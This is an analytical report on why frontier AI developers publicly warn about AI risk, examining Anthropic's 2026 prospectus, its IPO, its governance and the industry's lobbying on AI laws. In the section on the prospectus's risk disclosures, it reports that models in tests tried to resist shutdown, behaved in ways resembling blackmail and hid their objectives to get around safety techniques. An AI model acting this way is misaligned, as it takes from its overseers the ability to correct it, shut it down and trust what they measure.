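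The R Street Institute makes a gentler version of this argument, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It calls many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and accepts that companies may share their concerns, but the harm to competition is the same whether or not they do.

Frontier developers fit Yandle's theory badly in one respect. His bootlegger keeps quiet and lets the preacher make the case for regulation, whereas Altman and Amodei have publicly warned of AI's dangers themselves. Some of their employees also fill both roles, since they fear extinction and own shares.

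The theory does suggest one good test of a developer's motives. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist with long government experience, finds that coalitions of this kind appear under every US administration, but that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one to the next. A developer that cared mainly about getting a rule passed would therefore change its argument when the administration changed, but keep asking for the same rule. It might stress extinction to one president and competition with China to the next. A developer that cared mainly about the danger would keep making the same argument even when officials were tired of hearing it.

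### Doubt as a product

In the best-documented cases of companies misleading the public about a danger, the companies played it down. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research and disputing that the link had been proved. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo describing the strategy.

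Oil companies later did something similar. In 2017, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's internal documents with its newspaper advertorials. About 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, while 12% of the advertorials did.

A company that manufactures doubt can profit by delaying regulation, even if it eventually loses the scientific argument. If a product earns $5 billion a year, each extra year of dispute before regulators act is worth $5 billion, and a research institute costs far less. An AI developer following this model would call the evidence of harm immature, pay for more studies and oppose binding rules until the studies were finished. It would express more worry in internal documents than in its advertisements, much as Coxon alleged of AI executives.

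The theory has difficulty explaining why three heads of AI developers signed a statement that AI might end humanity, since cigarette companies signed nothing comparable about cigarettes. But it could still be right about particular harms, because a developer can warn about catastrophe in general while disputing the evidence for the specific harms that a bill or lawsuit would make it pay for. Doubt by itself is also weak evidence for the theory in the case of AI, because honest experts disagree about the risk. By the 1960s researchers had counted large numbers of deaths among smokers, but there are no past human extinctions to count.

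### Promises that help to make themselves true

The cheap-talk model treats the facts as fixed, but sociologists of expectations study cases in which listeners' responses change the facts. Harro van Lente worked on technological promises in the early 1990s, and Mads Borup and colleagues surveyed the field in 2006. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), their central point is that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

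Moore's law is a standard example of a technological promise. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. Chip makers began to plan around the forecast because each expected its rivals to meet it, and their spending helped make it true.

An AI developer that understood this would make bold forecasts with dates and numbers, and would aim them at people who could supply money, computing power or labour. It could still sincerely believe those forecasts. If it forecasts very powerful AI within three years and investors respond by paying for the data centres, the forecast may come true. Warnings can work the same way if they make AI sound powerful, as Serazio argues they do.

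In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim studied national promises about technology by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of a desirable future that people think science and technology can deliver, and that institutions support and act out in public. The United States promoted its vision of nuclear power through the "Atoms for Peace" programme, while South Korea tied the technology to national development. Once people accept such a vision, its assumptions become hard to see, and a government's choice starts to look inevitable.

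Several visions of AI are still competing. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed manifesto-style texts and found three: one centred on existential risk, one on unleashing the technology, and one on present harms and inequality. They argue that each could narrow the range of policies governments consider.

### Two essays by rival chief executives

Barkett asks whether AI companies now produce imaginaries as states once did. He compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000). Both describe a future with very powerful AI to the general public. Through close reading, he finds that both use the same four moves to build their authority.

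Barkett calls the first self-exemption, in which an author rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei begins by saying that he has mostly avoided writing about AI's benefits because he did not want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts cures for most cancers, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett argues that the opening is not just ordinary hedging, because a real hedge would have narrowed the predictions that followed. His evidence that Altman makes the same move is thin. It is a short admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which concedes a risk without rejecting the role of prophet.

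Altman and Amodei also present artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, as the next stage of history. Barkett calls this teleological naturalization. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed research and heavy investment to "deep learning worked". Amodei suggests that AI will speed humanity towards democracy and the rule of law, where humanity "was already headed".

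Altman and Amodei mention problems and then move past them, which Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment. Altman answers the fear of lost jobs by saying that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei goes further and lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world. He still guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and says he is open to 1,000 years of progress.

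The last move, implicit indispensability, makes the companies seem necessary to the future without presenting them as businesses. Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors. Both use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the people building the technology, and neither mentions another way of building it.

Barkett argues that chief executives' essays help to create the role of steward of humanity's technological future, and with it the interests of whoever fills that role. A sceptic could say that the executives are simply writing what they need to raise capital and win favourable laws, since talk of inevitability supports the valuation and talk of curing disease keeps regulators friendly. Barkett calls this reading "not wrong" but incomplete, because it assumes that the companies already had a settled set of interests and chose words to serve them. If the essays were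 only public relations, he concludes, disclosure rules might be enough. But if they help to give the companies their authority, governments would need forums where the companies have to appear as commercial actors and where outsiders can propose other futures.

His main argument for this is that two rivals with different cultures wrote essays with the same structure, even though they had good reason to sound different. He concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. A simpler explanation is that the two men absorbed many of the same ideas during their years together at OpenAI, where Amodei worked until the end of 2020.

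Two texts are too few to separate these explanations. Barkett says that other developers, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, still need study, and that he has no evidence about how readers responded. Studying essays by futurists who don't run companies would help even more. If they make the same four moves, the moves are features of the genre and have little to do with leading an AI developer. Since both essays are mainly about benefits, Barkett's study explains how developers make promises much better than it explains why they give warnings.

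### When warnings repeat the sales pitch

Vinsel's idea of criti-hype fills part of that gap. He introduced the word in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's claims about the enormous power of its product but predicts a terrible future instead of a wonderful one. One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media companies' power over their users. Such criticism gives the company free publicity, and a critic who says the product doesn't work is far more dangerous to it. Vinsel was writing about outsiders, so applying his term to Altman or Amodei stretches it, since a company that issues the warning itself doesn't need a gullible critic to do so.

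Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected the ways in which talk of existential risk might benefit AI companies:

- It makes their technology seem powerful and sophisticated.
- It gives executives influence over policy, as the people who understand the danger and can prevent it.
- It can lead to burdensome rules that large companies survive and small ones do not.
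- It lets companies call for regulation of future systems while avoiding it for the ones they sell, and draws attention away from matters such as copyright and surveillance.
- It makes the work sound important, which helps with recruitment.
- It encourages investment by suggesting that AI will be extremely powerful.

They add that media companies also benefit from drama and from a tendency to see pessimists as clever. They also say that academics who discuss extinction may unintentionally serve corporate interests.

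The list is useful, but Bristow and colleagues compiled it from other people's arguments and measured nothing themselves. They also withheld some of their references because the subject was sensitive, so readers cannot trace every claim. They state as fact that the talk benefits companies, although a few pages earlier they say that people disagree about this. They leave out the harms to companies, such as frightened customers and stricter laws.

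*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the critics' causal claim. Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but so are many other people, and companies in most industries prefer to regulate themselves. Talk of extinction may even strengthen the case for regulating AI now. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* supports the critics in one respect, because it finds that interest in existential risk brought governments closer to the industry and that most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies. This benefited the companies, but it doesn't show that they talked about existential risk for that reason.

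These theories differ most in their predictions about who will warn, which audience they will warn, and what the company will do when warning starts to hurt it. The table lists each theory's predictions and includes sincere belief for comparison.

| Theory | Who warns | About what | To whom | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | Leading developers | Very capable models, in terms that justify licences or compulsory tests | Legislators and regulators | Leading developers oppose rules that would hurt smaller rivals most, or support rules that burden only themselves |
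| Bootleggers and Baptists | Sincere outsiders, with quiet support from companies | Whatever danger the current government takes seriously | Legislators and voters | Companies lead the moral campaign themselves and keep to it when they lose money by it |
| Manufactured doubt | Independent scientists and former staff, while companies reassure | Harms that companies call unproven | Customers, courts and legislators | Internal documents are no more worried than public statements, and companies publish damaging findings promptly |
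| Sociology of expectations | Developers that need money, computing power or staff | The great power that AI will soon have, often with dates | Investors, suppliers and recruits | Forecasts stay the same as the need for resources rises and falls |
| Sociotechnical imaginaries | Heads of leading developers | Obstacles on the way to a future they treat as inevitable | Humanity in general | The same leaders treat stopping, or public control, as a serious option |
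| Criti-hype | Critics and journalists who accept the companies' claims | The product's extraordinary power, seldom its failures | The press and the public | Investment and sales fall as the warnings spread |
| Sincere belief | Anyone who judges the danger high, with or without a stake | The same danger in private and in public | Every audience, including those who dislike hearing it | Warnings change with the audience or the company's interests while the evidence stays the same |

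## How do investors shape what developers say?

Sociologists of expectations predict that developers will aim bold forecasts at people who can fund their work, and frontier developers need a great deal of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. At that rate the commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue, so the company is betting on very fast growth and needs its lenders, suppliers and shareholders to believe in that growth too.

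Anthropic had plenty of cash when it sold shares. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion before the sale and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Investors have influence over the company because of its spending plans.

Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. In November it sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies computing equipment, has offered to help finance Anthropic's payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock. Google paid about $10 billion for its shares, but the further financing that Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. A long pause in training would hurt such shareholders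 by reducing both the value of their shares and their sales.

The message that best suits investors is that AI will be enormously powerful and that this company can control the danger. A weak product would not justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and customers and governments would not tolerate an uncontrollable one. In a video Anthropic showed prospective investors, Amodei said "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He added that the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. The founders' letter to investors likewise promised faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases if people manage AI well.

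Investment analysts ask about danger mainly where it could cost the company money. In *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) assessed the company on revenue, capital, computing power, governance and its "moat" (whatever keeps competitors away). He called rogue AI "a real investment risk" in an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, but treated it as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases or a loss of trust among business customers.

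Anthropic's pitch in November centred on miracles rather than extinction, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction is meant to attract investors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because investors had heard the company's warnings for years and may not have needed a reminder of how powerful its product might become.

### Can a careful company stay at the frontier?

Some people who worry about AI safety think a developer's good intentions hardly matter, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Only big technology companies and large investors can fund the training of a leading model, and they can choose among several developers. A developer that holds back a finished model for the public's sake offers them a worse return, so unless it changes course, they will back a rival. On this view, a developer keeps its safety commitments only until they become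 expensive, and its policy staff are ordinary lobbyists.

A developer that gives up a little growth to be more careful can quickly fall behind. Suppose two developers start with the same training budget, and one doubles it every year while the more careful one multiplies it by only 1.8. After five years, the first spends 32 times what it did at the start and the second about 19 times, or 59% as much as the first. The careful company will fail if customers want only the best model, but it may do quite well in second or third place if the market has room for several companies.

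The most common example of investors' influence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had full legal power over the company but could not use it. However, the directors had said only, and vaguely, that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, so nobody knows whether a board that could point to a dangerous model would have fared better.

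Anthropic's leaders argue that safety is good for business. They hope for a "race to the top", in which a careful developer wins customers and its rivals have to copy it. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. Competition can evidently spread a practice, at least when it requires fairly few resources.

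Anthropic's S-1 presents the company's "safety-focused positioning" as a draw for enterprise customers, but it also treats precaution as a competitive disadvantage. Both can be true because customers pay for some kinds of safety and not others. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak account numbers, because a leak would hurt the bank. It gains almost nothing noticeable from a safeguard that makes a stranger slightly less likely to build a biological weapon with the model, and it may resent having harmless requests refused. The race to the top should therefore improve reliability much more than it reduces catastrophic risk, which Anthropic's founders say worries them most.

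Delaying a release is the most expensive precaution, because Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on its recent models. Its sales rose 45% in the third quarter, which was poor by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. If postponing a release for a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's sales, it would lose about $570 million at the third-quarter rate.

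A company with $131 billion in hand can afford some unprofitable caution, so the claim that *only* profit-maximisers survive is too strong. But it still can't risk falling far behind, and this affects what it says as well as what it does. Whether sincere or greedy, a developer in that position would prefer caution that binds its rivals too, so we would expect it to call for that. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic does so. It would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it thinks that slowing down at the frontier works only if the whole industry does it.

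### How liability changes speech

Before the S-1 appeared, the news site The State of AI wrote that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". Discussing it in the S-1 is riskier, because investors can sue over what that document says. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can recover losses if a registration statement such as the S-1 contained a false statement about something important, or was misleading because it left out a fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors, the officers who sign and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

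Essays and interviews carry less legal risk. Investors can sue over them under a separate rule against fraud, which also covers private companies that sell shares, but they must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. A reader who owns no shares has no claim under this rule, even if the essay frightened them.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the speaker does not hold it, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. If Anthropic had included Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity in such a statement, investors could have asked what it was based on, so a lawyer would probably advise leaving the number out, whatever Amodei believes.

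Courts also refuse to enforce vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery. In 2009 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the bank JPMorgan Chase because its claim to "set the standard" for integrity was too general for any investor to rely on. Before trading opened on 19 November, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). Investors would struggle to sue over a statement this general. It would be much easier to sue over a false claim that the company had run a particular test on a particular model, so the law gives a developer that wants credit for safety a reason to be vague about it.

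Companies have an incentive to mention every danger. An investor who loses money can hardly complain about a risk that the company listed, and adding one more risk takes almost no effort. Such a warning is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large. But a company may not describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 an appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for telling them that its risks were unchanged after it had discovered a security flaw in its social network, Google+.

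US authorities have also punished companies for exaggerating what their AI can do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged he had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

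Those cases were about existing products, so investigators could look at what the software did. They can't test a forecast that AI may kill everyone in ten years that way. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore has more freedom to make predictions to investors now than it had in its S-1.

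### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the best available evidence of how a frontier developer describes danger when it can be sued. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages, while *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) gives the total as 409. Long lists of risks are normal in such filings, but this one also includes an unusual warning that the product might end humanity.

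DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the one-sentence warning in full. In it, Anthropic states that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and people in the industry, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build or run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic adds that misuse, weapons and a high degree of autonomy would make this more likely.

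So the sentence reports that some people are worried without giving the company's own view. It doesn't mention that one of those people is the chief executive, or that Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, had publicly backed Coxon's warning a month earlier. Although Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he was far blunter than the filing.

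Anthropic's earlier essays were also blunter. In "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, the company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei told humanity to wake up. Both essays were addressed to the public, and a reader who went from them to the S-1 might think the company had become much less worried.

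Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much the company would give up for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Lawyers' habits, the obvious innocent explanation, don't account for the S-1's avoidance of the first person when it discusses extinction. The company evidently chose to avoid it there, because elsewhere the S-1 uses "we" and "our" freely about other alarming risks. It says that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says that "we may be unable to adequately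 assess or mitigate the resulting risks" if capabilities grow faster than safeguards.

The charge is weaker against the rest of the risk section, where Anthropic discloses serious risks. According to DMNews, Anthropic wrote that in tests its models had tried to resist being shut down and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail", and that the most capable ones could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Nolan found a warning that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment may decline. She also found a statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

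Liability can explain this pattern. Anthropic had the test results, and leaving them out might have misled investors. Whether humanity will survive is a matter of opinion, and a cautious lawyer would want as little opinion in the document as possible. The filing is therefore better evidence of what the models have done than of what Anthropic's leaders fear, and Hubinger is a better source on those fears.

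The most awkward part of the filing concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same. Mowshowitz identifies this as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, quoted by DMNews, accused the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage". But the S-1 also warns investors, in passages quoted by Carpenter, that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred", and that a flaw in one Claude model could spread to the next and compound. Because investors read about the danger and the advantage in the same document, the accusation that Anthropic tells each audience a different story is less convincing. The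 more serious objection remains that Anthropic is deliberately pursuing something it says it may fail to control.

### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. By the Sunday before pricing, investors had ordered nearly seven times that many, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. The company raised the offer to 980 million shares and the price to $83, and the banks later used their option to sell 147 million more. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The next day they closed at $88.91, which made the company worth about $400 billion less than at the first trade.

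DMNews presents it as striking that investors read about existential risk and still bought $81 billion of shares. The price is not evidence that they disbelieved the warning or were attracted by it, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

Suppose an investor expects $83 to grow to $166 in ten years if she buys an Anthropic share, or to $120 if she buys government bonds. If she comes to believe there is a 20% chance of human extinction in that time, the average value of the share across all outcomes falls to about $133, and that of the bonds to $96. The share is still worth 38% more than the bonds, so she has no reason to sell it. Someone who expects extinction might save less and spend more, and if many people did so, interest rates would rise. But interest rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them rich.

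Smaller catastrophes should affect the share price more, though still not in proportion to the harm, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would lose the $1.5 trillion and other people would bear most of the remaining cost. DMNews argues that people can invest to share in the gains but can't pay to avoid the harm.

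The doubts investors voiced in public were about more familiar matters, such as Anthropic's valuation and when to buy its shares. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who thought the valuation too high given the uncertainty about the company's lasting competitive advantage and the size of its market. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher said that shares are often a better buy long after a company lists.

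The sale suggests that a developer can publish very alarming warnings and still raise a record sum, but it cannot show what Anthropic would have raised without them. Dina reports that over the summer investors had expected the company to be valued at $2 trillion, but the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, had since fallen 13% from its October peak. On the day Anthropic set the price, critics also published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called the company unsafe. Nobody can separate the effects of the warnings, the market and the statement. If the warnings cost Anthropic little, they were not a costly signal, and investors and the public should not treat them as proof of sincerity.

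### Who can overrule the investors?

Anthropic's new shareholders have very little formal power. According to its S-1, the ordinary shares that the public bought carry one vote each, and those that Google, Nvidia and the other partners bought carry none except where the law requires it. On most matters, a single special share held by a company that the seven co-founders own carries 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

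However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the S-1, the trust is meant to help Anthropic balance its goals responsibly. In principle, it could replace directors who cared too much about profit.

Outside experts doubt that it would. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) collects several of their comments to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that the trustees have no say in daily decisions, and a former employee did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said power lies with the trust and the founders together, so the public either trusts them to balance society's interests or does not. Mowshowitz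 points out that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Public benefit status allows directors to put safety before profit, but it barely obliges them to. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because of their duty to shareholders. A public benefit corporation can refuse such an offer. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, and in a listed company they need to hold about $2 million of stock.

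Some investors may dislike even this much freedom. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's status could lead them to discount the stock. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

These arrangements protect the founders from investors but give the public much less protection from the founders. Anthropic's outside shareholders could not have ordered it to soften its language about extinction. They can still influence the company through the share price, because a high price makes it cheaper to raise money and pay staff in shares, and makes the founders richer. The founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares, worth nearly $2 billion, in the offering.

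Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges are generous, but the founders still have reason to care about the share price. A founder with $10 billion who keeps the promise still has $2 billion, and the good that the other $8 billion can do also depends on the price. A pledge that the donor can revoke is also weaker evidence of sincerity than a gift already made.

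Investors with more leverage can press a company to change its structure, as they did at OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit that capped investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest ones. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October OpenAI's company became a public benefit corporation without those caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of it and Microsoft about 27%.

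Investors got OpenAI to change how it divides its profits, but public officials preserved some of the company's constraints. OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control and dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still appoints the company's board, and OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

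### OpenAI's unpublished filing

OpenAI has also submitted an S-1, but the public cannot read it because the submission is confidential. The company announced the submission in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

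By September the explanation for OpenAI's IPO delay had changed. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said that the window had moved to 2027. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that markets were not to blame. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, connected the delay with growing public concern about AI. Either account could be true, or both. A company would wait if it wanted a higher price or if it thought the moment too dangerous, but only the second reason makes a good impression.

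Waiting to go public also postpones disclosure. OpenAI publishes essays and safety reports on its models, and the rule against fraud covers what it tells private investors, but the public has not seen its list of risks to its business. SEC rules let a company keep its draft registration statement confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, so OpenAI's list may stay private well into 2027.

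## How do regulation and political pressure shape what developers say?

A lobbying letter carries far less legal risk than an S-1, but it can be just as revealing because the company has to name the clauses it wants changed. A chief executive can call for regulation in a speech while committing to very little, but the company's requests to legislators show which rules it would accept and, usually, who would pay for them.

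### A licence in Washington, an exemption in Brussels

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. He also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects. The licensing requirement would have applied first to OpenAI and its few closest rivals. Any company trying to catch up later would have needed the same licence, and the leaders would already have had years of practice at getting one. Capture theory predicts almost exactly this request, but Altman would probably have made the same one if he meant what he said.

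OpenAI took a different position in the European Union, where the draft AI Act put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Officials were considering whether to include general-purpose models. In a September 2022 paper to officials, which TIME magazine later obtained, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself high-risk, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. On that view, the company selling the recruitment software would bear most of the cost of complying, and OpenAI little. In May 2023, the week after his Senate appearance, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he took that back within days. The text that the European Parliament approved in June did not class all general-purpose models as high-risk, though it gave their makers some duties.

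OpenAI asked for less regulation where its request was more likely to matter. The AI Act was well on its way to becoming law, while no bill proposed the licences OpenAI supported for powerful future models. It is still consistent to want those licences and light rules for GPT-3.

Altman later abandoned the licensing proposal. In May 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A company following Yandle's theory would have changed its argument but kept asking for the rule, so OpenAI probably did not spend those years steadily pursuing a licence to shut out competitors. Altman may have changed his mind about what regulation would do, or he may have told each government what it would welcome.

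### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have directly affected only very rich companies, but many startups feared that Meta and others would stop giving away models the startups relied on.

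OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. This was compatible with Altman's request for a national licence, but Congress was not close to creating one, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rule. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

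Anthropic took a middle position, offering in July 2024 to support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred and to creating a new state agency for frontier models. It preferred to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe, with courts considering the quality of their safety plans. Legislators accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

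Anthropic's amendments saved money for every company the bill covered. They also moved some of the risk to the public, because a penalty imposed after a catastrophe is useless if the catastrophe is large enough. The amendments would not have put smaller rivals at a disadvantage, so Anthropic was behaving like an ordinary company that wants lighter regulation rather than one that wants to keep competitors out.

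Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying it would prefer a federal standard but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. The month before, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or an agreement with a federal testing centre. That would have spared OpenAI most of the additional cost. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

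Anthropic's endorsement was not a costly signal. The company already published most of what the law requires, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in that amount about every eight minutes.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Clark complained that large fines for technical violations were a risk to smaller companies. This was a poor objection, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, including Anthropic. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's SB 53 and cut the highest fine to $3 million, then signed it in December. OpenAI and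 Anthropic both welcomed the final act, which required little more of them than SB 53 already did.

### One rule for the whole country

Large developers would save the most if Congress overrode state AI laws, which is called preemption. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from these laws in March 2025, in the same letter in which it recommended banning DeepSeek's models. In return, it offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. The ban would have saved all developers money, but state residents would have lost protections without gaining federal ones.

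Amodei opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in the *New York Times* in June, calling it "far too blunt", and asked for a national transparency standard. The ban would have saved Anthropic money too, so his opposition is better evidence of sincerity than the company's endorsement of SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

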